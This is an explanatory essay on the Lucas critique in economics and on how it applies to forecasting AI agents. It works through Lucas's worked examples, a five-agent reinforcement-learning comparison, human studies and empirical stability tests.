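# The Lucas critique and the prediction of AI agents: when past behavior stops being a guide

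## What the Lucas critique says

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics about the limits of forecasting from past behavior. People behave as they do partly because of the rules they live under, so even a regular pattern in their behavior can break when the rules change. Economists now cite the version that the American economist Robert Lucas gave in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which circulated in draft from 1973 and was published in 1976. He was criticizing the large statistical models that governments then used to compare tax and monetary plans. The same problem arises whenever someone has to forecast what an agent will do after its circumstances change, whether the agent is a household, a firm or a piece of software.

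Suppose a purchasing agent, either a clerk or a program, has bought a part from supplier A in 48 of the last 50 weeks. A charges 10 a unit and B charges 11, and in the other two weeks A had run out. Next week A's price rises to 12. The record still gives a 96 percent chance of an order to A, but that figure may now be useless, because the record fits two kinds of agent equally well. An agent that compares prices every week will switch to B at once, while one that settled on A long ago and stopped looking will keep buying from A.

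The *regime* is the set of rules, payoffs and constraints that the agent faces, which here means the two price lists and what is in stock. The agent's *decision rule* maps what it observes to what it does. *Re-optimization* means recomputing the decision rule to suit a changed regime, which the first purchasing agent does and the second doesn't. The 96 percent is a *reduced-form relation*, a statistical pattern in past behavior estimated without modeling the choices behind it. *Deep parameters* are the features that a forecaster assumes will stay fixed when the regime changes, such as a preference for paying less. Economists usually look for them in preferences and technology. *Modern Macroeconomics in Practice*, an overview from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explains the critique by treating preferences and technology as invariant to the government's rule, and private decision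 rules as dependent on it.

The word "policy" has two meanings in this subject. In economics, a policy is something a government sets, so it is part of the agent's surroundings. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, a policy is the agent's own way of acting. "A change of policy" can therefore mean that the world changed and the agent stayed the same, or the reverse. Calling a policy in the economic sense a "regime" and one in the reinforcement learning sense a "decision rule" avoids the ambiguity.

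### The argument

An econometric model is a system of equations. Economists fit it to historical data and then, as Lucas and Sargent describe in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, use the fitted version to estimate what alternative government plans would bring about. In its general form the standard model is

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t (output, prices, employment), x(t) is the outside forces acting on it, including those the government controls, and ε(t) is a random shock. The economist chooses the form of F beforehand and estimates θ, a list of fixed numbers, from past data. One entry in θ might be the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. The economist can then easily compare two tax plans by running the equations forward with each plan's path of tax rates in x and seeing which result looks better.

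All of this depends on θ staying the same whichever path is chosen for x. Lucas challenged that assumption by asking where θ comes from. F and θ summarize the decision rules of households and firms, and in economic theory those rules are the best available to each agent in its situation. Nobody can work out the best rule for a future in which taxes and prices follow "arbitrary" paths. A household deciding how much to save needs some view of its later income and the taxes on it, and that view shapes its decision rule and therefore θ. An economist who holds θ fixed while changing the behavior of x is assuming that people's views about taxes stay the same no matter what happens to taxes.

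His replacement has two equations:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The first equation describes the regime. The government sets x by a rule G that responds to the state of the economy, λ holds the parameters of that rule, and η(t) is a disturbance. The second equation is the old model, except that θ is now a function of λ. A change of regime therefore changes both the path of x and how everybody responds to x. The standard method captures only the change in the path.

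The economist therefore needs the whole function θ(λ), but a record from a single regime, however long, gives its value at only one λ. To get the rest, the economist needs either data from several regimes or a theory that derives the decision rules from deep parameters, which is why economists who accepted the critique went looking for such parameters.

### Why good short-term forecasts are no evidence

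The models forecast the next few quarters well, as Lucas repeatedly acknowledged, and in the 1970s this was the obvious reply to his critique. Under the standard theory, which takes θ to be fixed, a model that makes small errors over the next quarter is also reliable for comparing long-run plans.

Lucas noticed, though, that forecasters did not act as if θ were fixed. They mostly ignored the annual data from 1929 to 1946, although more observations, especially extreme ones, should improve the estimate of a fixed quantity. They re-estimated their equations often. If an equation's forecasts had been too high for several quarters, they lowered its intercept by the average error. This adjustment explains why the actual forecasts of the Wharton model, one of the large American models, were more accurate than the forecasts from its published equations. Lucas had no objection to these practices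 as forecasting, because they are a sensible way to track a quantity that changes over time.

The economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had written down a model of such a target, in which θ takes a random step every period:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ζ(t+1)

Over one quarter, θ moves by a single small step, so a forecaster who keeps adjusting will do fine. The variance of the accumulated steps grows without limit, and over a hundred quarters it is a hundred times as large. A model can therefore have an excellent record of forecasting the next quarter but provide no information about the long run.

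The main worry is a change in λ, rather than random drift in θ. While a regime lasts, λ stays fixed and so does θ(λ), apart from some drift from other causes such as new technology. Every successful forecast in that period therefore tests θ only at the old λ, not at the new one. This part of the argument carries over most directly to other kinds of agents. A forecaster can predict the purchasing agent correctly for fifty weeks running and still have no evidence about what it does when A's price rises.

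### A permanent supplement to income

The first worked example in Lucas's paper concerns household spending. It starts from Milton Friedman's theory that a household spends a steady fraction k of its *permanent income*, meaning the constant income stream that would be worth as much as the uneven one it actually expects:

permanent income(t) = (1 − β) × [y(t) + β·E y(t+1) + β²·E y(t+2) + …]

In this example, y is the household's own income, E denotes the household's forecast, and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the household values income one period later relative to income now.

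To turn this into something an economist can estimate, one has to know how the household forecasts. Suppose its income has a slow-moving part, which shifts by lasting random steps, and a transitory part, which comes and goes. John Muth had shown in 1960 that the best forecast is then a weighted average of past incomes, with weights (1 − m), (1 − m)m, (1 − m)m² and so on, going back in time. (Lucas writes λ for this weight too; m avoids a clash with the regime parameters.) If most of the ups and downs are transitory, m should be close to 1, so that the average reaches far back. Putting the forecast into the formula for permanent income gives an equation in which every term is observable except u(t), a random error:

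c(t) = k(1 − β)·y(t) + kβ(1 − m)·[y(t) + m·y(t−1) + m²·y(t−2) + …] + u(t)

An economist watching this household would predict its behavior well with the equation for years, whether they derived the equation from theory or found it by trial and error.

Then the government announces a supplement s to the household's income, every period, forever. The household knows about it and believes it. Permanent income rises by s immediately, and spending rises by k·s immediately. The economist who adds s to income in the old equation gets something else. In that equation the supplement counts in full only after it has worked its way into the average of past incomes, so the forecast rise in spending, n periods after the start, is

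k·s·(1 − β·m^(n+1))

To illustrate the size of the error, suppose k = 0.9, β = 0.95, m = 0.7 and s = 100. The household spends 90 more in every period, starting with the first. The old equation gives an increase of about 30 in the first period, 48 in the second and 76 in the fifth.

One might answer that the forecast gets there eventually, so the equation is at least right in the long run. It is right for a constant supplement. If instead the supplement grows by 3 percent a period, the forecast settles at about 40 percent of the true response (with the same made-up values) and never gets any closer. Lucas also considers a supplement made of random payments that average zero. Average spending then stays the same, in fact and in the forecast. But transitory income has become noisier, so the household ought to give less weight to its latest income, and an economist who keeps the old weights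 will get the variance of spending wrong permanently. (Lucas's text has the weight m falling in this case. That looks like a slip, since noisier income calls for a longer average and hence a higher m.)

Only the averaging equation stopped working. It summarized the household's behavior well as long as past income was the best guide to future income. The values of k and β did not change, and neither did the formula for permanent income. The household still forecasts its income and spends a fixed fraction of the result. Lucas therefore calls the error correctible, because somebody who knows the formula and the announcement can work out the right answer.

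### A tax credit that comes and goes

The second example concerns estimates by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson of how strongly American firms' equipment purchases respond to tax changes. Their method treated each change as permanent. That assumption is wrong for an investment tax credit meant to fight recessions, because such a credit is supposed to be temporary. It works by getting firms to buy this year instead of later.

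Lucas sets up an industry whose firms can buy and resell machines at the going price. A machine costs 1. With a credit at rate Ψ the firm pays only 1 − Ψ. After a year a fraction δ of the machine has worn away, and the firm values what remains at the price of new equipment *in that year*, credit included. If r is the yearly cost of capital, then using a machine for a year costs the firm (leaving the profits tax aside)

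(1 + r)(1 − credit now) − (1 − δ)(1 − credit expected next year)

The second half of this expression does the work. Suppose the credit is permanent. The firm buys at a discount, but its used machine also competes with discounted new ones, so the firm loses at resale much of what it gained at purchase. If the credit lapses next year, the firm has bought cheap and holds an asset at full price. With r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, which are the values in the paper, and a credit of 10 percent as an illustration, the costs come out like this:

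| Credit this year | Credit next year | Cost of using the machine for a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.290 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.261 |
| 10% | none | 0.176 |
| none | 10% | 0.375 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by 0.029. If the credit is instead on one year and off the next, the cost differs by 0.199 between off years and on years, partly because firms in an off year have good reason to wait. The industry's desired stock of capital changes in proportion to the cost, so switching on the alternating credit has about 6.9 times the effect of a permanent one (0.199/0.029).

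The paper gets there with probabilities. Let q be the chance that the credit is on next year if it is off now, and p the chance that it is on next year if it is on now. The effect of switching it on is then proportional to 1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ). A credit that hardly ever comes but stays once it has come (q near 0, p near 1) gives r + δ, which is Hall and Jorgenson's case. A frequent but always transitory credit (q near 1, p near 0) gives 2 + r − δ. The ratio is

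(2 + r − δ)/(r + δ) = 1.99/0.29, or about 7.

Lucas also considers a more realistic pattern, in which the credit stays off for five years on average and on for one (q = 1/5, p = 0). The ratio is still about 4.5.

He attaches several warnings to these numbers. The calculation lets firms reach their desired stock of capital within a single year, and a more realistic delay would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat. The ratio also compares years with the credit to years without it inside the stop-start regime, rather than comparing that regime with a world that has no credit. (On the figures in the table, this second comparison gives 0.114 against 0.029, or about 4.) None of this is an estimate for the American credit of 1962. That would require knowing what rule corporations thought the government was following, and the credit was so new that they may have had no clear idea. Even with these warnings,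 the same credit, at the same rate, can have several times the effect depending on what firms expect to come after it.

The third and most famous example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low (and output high) when inflation is high. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, describes the classic case of the fallacy as the belief that this pattern was a structural trade-off that a government could exploit. In the version in Lucas's paper, sellers see the price in their own market but can't tell whether it rose because demand for their product rose or because all prices are rising. They produce more whenever prices are higher than they expected. Suppose inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, and each extra point of it has gone with half a point of extra output. By that pattern, a government that raises average inflation to 6 percent would get two points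 more output. But once sellers expect 6 percent, the government gets no extra output, because only unexpected inflation raises it.

### The conditions Lucas attached

Accounts of the critique often omit that the new forecast in each example depends on the agents knowing the new regime. Lucas notes that if a government changes policy through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people find out gradually and may at first mistake the change for extra noise. Their decision rules may then change erratically, and economists cannot predict how. The same is true when a government tries to fool people. In such cases the old equation is unreliable, but economists can't make a forecast from the theory of permanent income either, because they don't know what the household believes.

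Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, which is part of his explanation for why constantly refitting models works as well as it does. One exception is an income tax surcharge that is announced as temporary. It cuts this year's disposable income but hardly changes permanent income, so households keep spending much as before, and the share of disposable income they spend jumps at once.

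The most important condition for an outside observer is that the observer and the agents "share a common view" of what the agents have to forecast. Lucas held that agents' responses become predictable only when there is some confidence that they do. An economist who understands the new regime exactly will still mispredict a household that has misunderstood it. Lucas concluded that governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond have to take citizens into their confidence. He also concluded that economists can compare one *rule* for setting taxes with another, but cannot evaluate a series of one-off decisions.

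Not much of this was new, as Lucas acknowledged. He credits the general viewpoint to Frank Knight's work of 1921 and its modern form to Muth. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, had proposed that firms' expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. One of his reasons was that economists need sensible predictions of how expectations would change if the structure of the system changed. Jacob Marschak had written in 1953 that a government predicting the effects of its decisions must allow for changes in the structure of the economy, including those the decisions themselves cause. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, trace the problem back to Ragnar Frisch in the 1930s. They also note that Marschak thought very few government decisions would change the structure,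 and that economists could re-estimate after those few, whereas Lucas thought that structure shifts systematically with the regime. This is an empirical disagreement about how often and how much people re-optimize.

### What the argument takes for granted about the agent

The critique contains a weak claim and a strong claim. The weak claim is that θ may change when the regime changes, so forecasters should not automatically trust the old θ. This requires only that some agents respond to the change. The strong claim is that a forecaster can calculate the new θ. This requires an agent whose decision rule was optimal under the old regime and who then computes the optimal rule for the new one. Similarly, Goutsmedt and colleagues regard Muth's hypothesis as one possible solution to the problem rather than a necessary part of it, although readers have conflated the two ever since.

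If the agent's rule was never optimal, estimates of its deep parameters can also fail when the regime changes. The blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) makes this argument against the school that Lucas founded. Its models infer everything from an assumed optimal solution for a representative agent, so they are as vulnerable as the models they replaced. In the purchasing example, suppose A had always charged 1 more per unit than B, and the program bought from A only because somebody had once entered it as the default. An analyst who assumes optimality will conclude that the program values A's parts by at least 1 more than B's, and will expect this preference to carry over into new regimes. But the supposed preference will disappear once somebody clears the default setting.

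With a trained AI system, neither assumption can be taken for granted. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs score well on the training situations. This is a kind of optimization, but it can stop well short of the best rule, and it doesn't directly shape what the system does in situations that never came up in training. Recomputation is the more doubtful assumption, because developers commonly freeze the network's numbers when training ends. From then on, the mapping from inputs to outputs stays the same even if the regime changes. Any re-optimizing has to happen inside that fixed mapping, while the network computes an answer.

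Lucas's household also has a fixed mapping. Its formula for permanent income never changes, but the formula takes expectations as an input, so new expectations produce new spending. A network might similarly contain a procedure that takes in a description of the current regime and works out what to do under it. Or it might contain something closer to the averaging equation, which suits only the network's training regime. As long as that regime lasts, an observer who has only the record of behavior can't tell which the network contains. There are also several kinds of agent between these two.

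## Five kinds of agent facing the same change

Some agents fall between the purchasing agent that compares prices every week and the one that stopped looking. They store some of what they learned earlier and recompute the rest, and what they have stored determines which changes they respond to. A problem with a single choice is enough to show this.

An agent stands at a starting point and goes Left or Right. Left leads to room A and then to outcome T1, worth 4. Right leads to room B and then to outcome T2, worth 2. Each room has one exit, so the agent chooses only at the start. The agent repeats the problem until its learning has settled, and by then it always goes Left.

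An experimenter now makes one of two changes. In a *reward change*, the reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1 and the routes stay the same. In a *route change*, the rewards stay the same but the experimenter swaps the exits, so that A leads to T2 and B leads to T1. Right is the better choice after either change, because it gives 2 instead of 1 after the reward change and 4 instead of 2 after the route change.

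The agent learns of the change only inside the rooms. The experimenter puts it in room A and room B several times each, and each time it walks out through the exit and collects what is there. It never makes the trip from the start during this stage. Then the experimenter returns it to the start and records which way it goes. It has now seen enough to work out that Right is better, but it has never had a bad result from going Left. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) traces the logic of such tests to Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes. The payoffs of 4, 2 and 1 come from a laboratory test for reinforcement-learning systems in *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020).

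### What each agent stores and what it computes

**Frozen rule.** This agent stores one instruction, to go Left at the start. Nothing that happens in the rooms affects that instruction, so the agent goes Left after both changes.

**Cached action values.** This agent stores a number for each action, Q(Left) = 4 and Q(Right) = 2, and takes the action with the higher number. It also stores a value for each room, V(A) = 4 and V(B) = 2. Whenever it goes Left from the start, it corrects the number for Left:

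Q(Left) ← Q(Left) + α × [reward on the way + V(A) − Q(Left)]

The arrow means "replace by". The bracket holds the prediction error, the gap between what the agent has just found and what it had stored. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update. In general the formula also multiplies V(A) by a discount factor, because later rewards count for less, but here they count in full. Researchers call this method temporal-difference learning. They call an agent that relies on it *model-free*, because it has no record of what leads to what.

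After the reward change, the visits to room A bring V(A) down from 4 to 1. But the agent corrects Q(Left) only when it goes Left from the start, which it hasn't done since the change. Q(Left) is still 4 and Q(Right) is still 2, so the agent goes Left. After the route change, V(A) is 2 and V(B) is 4, both correct, and the agent goes Left again for the same reason.

**Successor representation.** This agent stores where an action leads separately from what the destination is worth. Let M(Left, T1) be the number of times the agent expects to reach T1 after going Left, and let w(T1) be what it takes T1 to be worth. Then

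Q(Left) = M(Left, T1) × w(T1) + M(Left, T2) × w(T2)

After training this gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 4, and the same sum for Right gives 2. The agent corrects the two parts by separate rules. The first runs whenever it reaches T1, and the second runs only when it goes Left from the start:

w(T1) ← w(T1) + α × [reward at T1 − w(T1)]

M(Left, x) ← M(Left, x) + α × [M(A, x) − M(Left, x)], for each outcome x

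After the reward change, the visits to room A bring w(T1) down to 1. Q(Left) is now 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, which is less than 2, so the agent goes Right on its first try. After the route change, the agent learns that room A leads to T2 and corrects M(A, T1) and M(A, T2). It doesn't correct M(Left, T1), because it hasn't gone Left. It still forecasts T1 after Left, computes Q(Left) as 4, and goes Left.

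Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed that an agent can learn such forecasts with the machinery of temporal-difference learning. In larger problems M counts expected visits to every situation along the way, with later visits discounted. If T is the table of one-step chances under the agent's present behavior, R is the list of rewards and γ is the discount factor, then

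V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR

Here I stands for the agent's current visit. The forecast only regroups the sum, so that the agent adds up visits first and brings in rewards at the end. Choosing then takes little computation, because one multiplication replaces working through all the later steps. However, the agent has to store M, which has a million entries for a problem with 1,000 situations.

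Russek and colleagues showed the same difference in a simulated grid maze. Their agent first wandered the maze and learned the forecasts. They then placed the agent on one square to teach it that the square held a reward, and at its first attempt from the start it took the shortest path there. When they instead put a barrier across its usual path and let it discover the barrier only from the square next to it, the agent still headed for the barrier. They found no parameter settings that prevented this.

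**Planner with current goals.** This agent stores a map of single steps (Left leads to A, A leads to T1, and so on) and the present worth of each outcome. When it has to choose, it starts from the outcomes and works backward:

V(s) = the highest value, over the available actions a, of R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′. After the reward change, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. After the route change, A is worth 2 and B is worth 4. The agent goes Right both times. Researchers call such agents *model-based*.

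**Planner with a cached goal.** This agent has the same map and does the same backward calculation, but it replaces the payoffs with a fixed score of 1 for T1 and 0 for everything else. This caused no errors in training, because T1 was the best outcome available. After the reward change, the agent may well register that T1's payoff is now 1, but its calculation doesn't use payoffs, so it still goes Left to reach T1. After the route change, it finds that Right leads to T1 and goes Right.

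A purchasing program can have a cached goal too. Suppose its owner set it to obtain A's parts because A paid a rebate. The program keeps ordering A's parts after the rebate ends, but if A closes its shop and sells through B's, the program immediately orders them there.

| Agent | What it keeps from earlier learning | First choice after the reward change | First choice after the route change |
|---|---|---|---|
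| Frozen rule | the instruction to go Left | Left | Left |
| Cached action values | a value for each action | Left | Left |
| Successor representation | a forecast of where each action leads | Right | Left |
| Planner with current goals | a map of single steps | Right | Right |
| Planner with a cached goal | a map of single steps, and T1 as the goal | Left | Right |

### What happens on later choices

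The frozen-rule agent and the cached-value agent have the same row in the table, but they separate if the experimenter lets them go on choosing after the reward change. Take a learning rate of 0.5. Going Left once moves Q(Left) from 4 to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5. Going Left again moves it to 1.75, which is below the 2 stored for Right. The cached-value agent therefore switches on its third choice, while the frozen-rule agent never does. (Neither does the planner with a cached goal, which gets the T1 it is after every time.)

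An agent that learns from its results may never adapt to a change that a planner adapts to, as the route change shows. Left now brings 2, so Q(Left) falls from 4 to 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on towards 2, but never below it. Q(Right) stays at 2, because the agent never goes Right and so never learns that Right now brings 4. An agent that always takes the action with the higher number will therefore go Left forever. The successor agent gets stuck in the same way, because its value for Left falls through the same numbers as it slowly corrects its forecast for Left.

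To keep an agent from getting stuck this way, designers of reinforcement-learning systems often make some of its choices random. After two trips Left, one random trip Right raises Q(Right) to 3, above the 2.5 for Left, and the cached-value agent switches. How long this takes depends on how often the agent experiments. A forecaster therefore needs to know both that an agent keeps learning and whether it will encounter evidence of the change.

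### What the record before the change can show

Before the change, all five agents go Left every time. However many choices an observer sees, the probabilities they initially assigned to the five kinds of agent should stay the same, because every Left is equally probable under all five hypotheses. Occasional random choices don't help if all five agents make them equally often. The observer has the same problem as someone who knows Lucas's θ(λ) at only one value of λ.

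*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) compared three closely related learning programs, all of which build a model of their surroundings. The three did about equally well on the original task, but after a local change in reward, only one found the new best behavior.

A past record is more useful if it contains some variation, but it must contain the kind of change that the observer wants to forecast. Suppose T1 had temporarily lost its worth on a few earlier occasions, and the agent had gone Right on its first choice each time. The observer could then rule out the frozen rule, the cached action values and the cached goal. The observer still couldn't predict how the agent would respond to a change in routes, because the successor agent and the planner with current goals behave alike when only the worth of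 T1 changes.

### New means and new ends

An agent can re-optimize its means without re-optimizing its ends, or the reverse. The planner with a cached goal immediately finds a new route to T1, but it keeps pursuing T1 after T1 stops being worth the trip. The successor agent drops T1 as soon as T1 loses its worth, but it keeps using an old forecast of how to get to places.

The planner with a cached goal is very good at getting around blocked paths, but it doesn't stop when its task becomes pointless. People often treat flexibility as a single quantity, so somebody who watches the planner get around a blocked path might wrongly infer that it understands its task and will stop once the task is pointless.

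An agent that adapts in only one respect can do worse than an agent that doesn't adapt at all. Suppose the experimenter makes both changes together, so that Left now leads to T2, worth 2, and Right leads to T1, now worth 1. The planner with current goals goes Left and gets 2. The frozen-rule agent and the cached-value agent do the same, but by luck. The other two agents go Right and get only 1. The successor agent has noticed that T1 is worth less but still expects to find it on the left, so it goes Right to avoid it. The planner with a cached goal has noticed that T1 is now on the right but still values it as before, so it goes Right to get it.

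Only the planner with current goals fits Lucas's strong claim, which requires an agent whose new decision rule a forecaster can calculate from payoffs and routes. The planner with a cached goal is just as easy to calculate if the forecaster knows that its goal is T1. The goal then serves as the deep parameter, and a forecaster who uses the payoffs instead will mispredict how this planner responds to the reward change.

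### Which of the five are people?

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues tested both changes on people. In their first experiment, 58 participants learned two chains of three pictures, each ending in a reward. The experimenters then started everyone at the middle pictures and either swapped the two rewards, swapped the links from the middle pictures to the end ones, or changed nothing. Then they asked which of the two first pictures people now preferred. Preferences shifted most after a swap of rewards, less after a swap of links, and least when nothing had changed. People also took longer to answer after a swap of links.

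None of the five agents does this. The frozen-rule and cached-value agents would not have moved, and the planner with current goals would have moved equally far both times. The successor agent would have ignored the swapped links, whereas people partly took them into account. A blend of successor representation and planning fitted the results best, and people may have answered more slowly because they fall back on planning when the links have changed.

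A rival explanation is that people may be planners who learn rewards faster than routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a 2026 study, includes simulations of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. With these rates and one visit to each room after the change, the planner with current goals makes the same choices as the successor agent in the Left/Right problem. After the reward change, it values T1 at 1.3 and goes Right. After the route change, it gives only a 30 percent chance that A leads to T2, so it values Left at 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 and Right at 2.6, and goes Left. After a second visit to each room, these values become 2.98 and 3.02 and the planner goes Right, whereas the successor agent would go Left however often it visited the rooms.

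The second experiment of Momennejad and colleagues, in which people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, included a relevant condition. In the equivalent version of the Left/Right problem, room B has a second exit, to an outcome T3 that is worth nothing during training, so the agent always leaves B for T2. Then the value of T3 rises to 5, and the agent sees this from inside B. A planner, even one that learns routes slowly, works out that Right is now worth more than 4 and goes Right. The successor agent also registers the 5, but its forecast for Right comes from training, when it always left B for T2. M(Right, T3) is therefore 0, and the agent goes Left.

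In the castle, people did worse in this condition than after an ordinary reward change, and no better than after a change of routes, although only a reward had changed. This counts against the slow-learning planner. It also shows that an agent using the successor representation responds to a new reward only where its old behavior already led, a limit that doesn't appear in the table. How people acquire such forecasts remains unknown, according to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*.

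### Mixtures in machines

Artificial systems also mix the types, and one common mixture plans a few steps ahead and then uses a stored value. Game-playing programs do this because they can't calculate to the end of the game. Suppose the cached-value agent looks one step ahead and compares V(A) with V(B) instead of Q(Left) with Q(Right). The visits to the rooms have corrected V(A) and V(B), so it now goes Right after both changes, exactly as the planner with current goals does. If a corridor is added between the start and each room, the agent's one-step search reaches only the corridors. Their stored values date from before the change, so it goes Left both times. Russek and colleagues tested an agent of this kind in their maze, and it failed to find the way to the new reward. Such an agent can adapt to nearby changes but keep acting on old values when changes are farther away, so an observer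 who sees it re-optimize in a small test learns little about how it will behave in a longer task.

Wan and colleagues describe two ways in which systems with a model of their surroundings still fail to adapt. Some systems correct their stored values only for the situation they are currently in, so the values for the starting situation never reflect the change. The researchers believe this partly explains why MuZero, a game-playing system that combines search with learned values, adapts poorly. In other systems, the model itself includes the old behavior. If a model predicts two steps ahead from the first action alone, its prediction depends on the second action the agent used to take.

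Another mixture uses the map to correct the cached values between choices. After the reward change, the agent might imagine going Left, arriving in room A, and finding it worth 1. Two such rehearsals lower Q(Left) to 1.75, so the agent's first real choice is Right. After the route change, two rehearsals of each action bring Left to 2.5 and Right to 3.5. The agent matches the planner if it has enough time to rehearse, and otherwise relies on its old values. Four experiments by Gershman, Markman and Otto suggest that planning and cached values also cooperate in people, rather than competing for control.

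Language models are another kind of mixture. The numbers in the network, called its *weights*, stay fixed while people use the model. But the model computes each action from everything in its *context window*, the text it can take in at one time, including instructions and the results of its earlier actions. Like Lucas's household, it can respond to news through a fixed mapping, so frozen weights don't make it a frozen-rule agent. It could in principle behave like any of the five kinds of agent. If the visits to the rooms are in its context, it might plan from them and go Right, or it might go Left because that worked in training.

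What the model works out in this way lasts only while the text is in its context. In a new session with an empty context, the model returns to its trained behavior and goes Left again, unless something outside the network, such as a file of notes, has recorded the change. An observer who sees the model correct itself in one session shouldn't expect the correction to carry over to the next.

### Adapting and being retrained

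Suppose the frozen-rule agent is a commercial product. It goes Left for two weeks after the reward change, until its developer notices the poor results and retrains it on the changed problem. From then on it goes Right. In a log of its choices, this looks much like the cached-value agent's delayed switch to Right, but here the developer did the re-optimizing. Without the retraining, the agent would still be going Left.

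To forecast the switch, an observer would have to know whether anyone at the developer is monitoring the results, whether the loss is large enough to justify retraining, and when the next version is due. Similarly, the models that Lucas criticized were accurate partly because forecasters kept adjusting them.

The difference shows up again at the next change. The retrained agent has a new frozen rule, "go Right", and will follow it just as rigidly, so an observer who took the first switch as a sign of adaptability will wrongly expect a second. Retraining can also leave the type of agent in doubt. If the developer retrains the planner with a cached goal after the reward change, the resulting agent may follow payoffs, or it may now pursue T2 for its own sake. Both go Right, so an observer can't distinguish them using the new record, just as they couldn't using the old one.

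Developers can also take away an agent's ability to adapt. The cached-value agent becomes a frozen-rule agent if its learning rate is set to zero. The planner with current goals also fails to adapt if its map and list of payoffs can't change, because it keeps planning for the old regime and goes Left every time. To re-optimize, an agent must be able both to recompute its choice and to update the information it uses to do so. An observer of a deployed system should therefore find out which parts can still change during use, and record the system's version with each choice.

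## How much people and firms re-optimize

Lucas gave reasons to expect θ to move when λ does, but how far it moves has to be measured. Economists usually estimate a reduced-form equation for people's behavior on data from before a regime change and again on data from after it, then test whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. If people recomputed their decision rules, the coefficients should change at around the time the regime did. If the coefficients stay the same, either people didn't respond or their response was too small to detect in the data.

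Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice: Theory Without Measurement*, built a database of every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence each gave. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique. They also tested an equation for British money demand, the amount of money people and firms choose to hold, for *super exogeneity*. An equation passes this test if its coefficients stay the same when the process behind its input variables changes. The money demand equation passed, and they report that numerous other studies similarly refute the critique for other relations.

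The lack of support in the survey may partly reflect a lack of testing. Federal Reserve economists Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer cite the same survey as evidence that careful tests of the critique's practical importance were hard to find.

### Which parameters stayed fixed after 1979

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, ran such a test on quarterly American data from 1966 to 1997. The regime in their test is the Federal Reserve's rule for setting its interest rate in response to inflation and output. The main date they considered for a change in the rule is October 1979, when the Fed changed its operating procedures under a new chairman, Paul Volcker. They first checked that the rule had changed. Estimated on data through the third quarter of 1979, the rule had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 afterwards. Formal tests gave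 weaker evidence of a change, so Estrella and Fuhrer relied partly on common knowledge about events at the Fed.

Estrella and Fuhrer then compared two ways of modeling everyone else. The backward-looking model predicts inflation and output from their own recent values, the interest rate and the *output gap*, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. Lucas warned about this kind of reduced-form relation. The forward-looking model starts from households and firms that optimize and forecast rationally, so its parameters are supposed to be deep. They also tried a version of the forward-looking model with errors that persist from quarter to quarter.

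The table gives the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the coefficients had never changed. A low probability is evidence that the coefficients changed.

| Model | One break, in 1979 | Three breaks, in 1979, 1982 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent errors | 0.0015 | 0.013 |

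The supposedly deep parameters changed, while the reduced-form ones showed little sign of changing, which is the opposite of what Lucas's argument implies.

There are some reasons for caution, though. The simple forward-looking model fitted so badly that its predictions of inflation went down when actual inflation went up, even in the years used to estimate it. Its break came entirely from the constants in its equations, which changed because average inflation and the average output gap changed. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the constants change, they could no longer reject stability for the other parameters. They also found a break in the backward-looking model, in the second quarter of 1983 (p = 0.019), when they estimated the break date from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

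The result shows that deriving a parameter from an optimization problem doesn't make it stable. It doesn't show whether households and firms re-optimized after 1979, because if a forward-looking model misdescribes people's aims, constraints or expectations, its parameters may shift with the regime while their actual preferences stay the same, as with the default setting that looked like a preference for supplier A.

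### Why a response can go unnoticed

A stable equation is compatible with people who re-optimize. For small changes in the regime,

change in θ ≈ (sensitivity of θ to λ) × (change in λ)

so the coefficients may hardly move if either factor is small. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, worked out how small the product might be for the American economy.

One of his examples concerns the share of one period's output gap that carries over into the next. Suppose the central bank starts raising interest rates by 2.5 points instead of 1.1 for each point of inflation, and by 1 point instead of 0.5 for each point of output. Researchers have estimated changes of about this size for the Fed. The share falls from 0.92 to 0.88 if people are moderately forward-looking, and from 0.65 to 0.37 if they are extremely forward-looking. The critique holds in both cases,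 but in the first the old share is nearly as good a guide as the new one.

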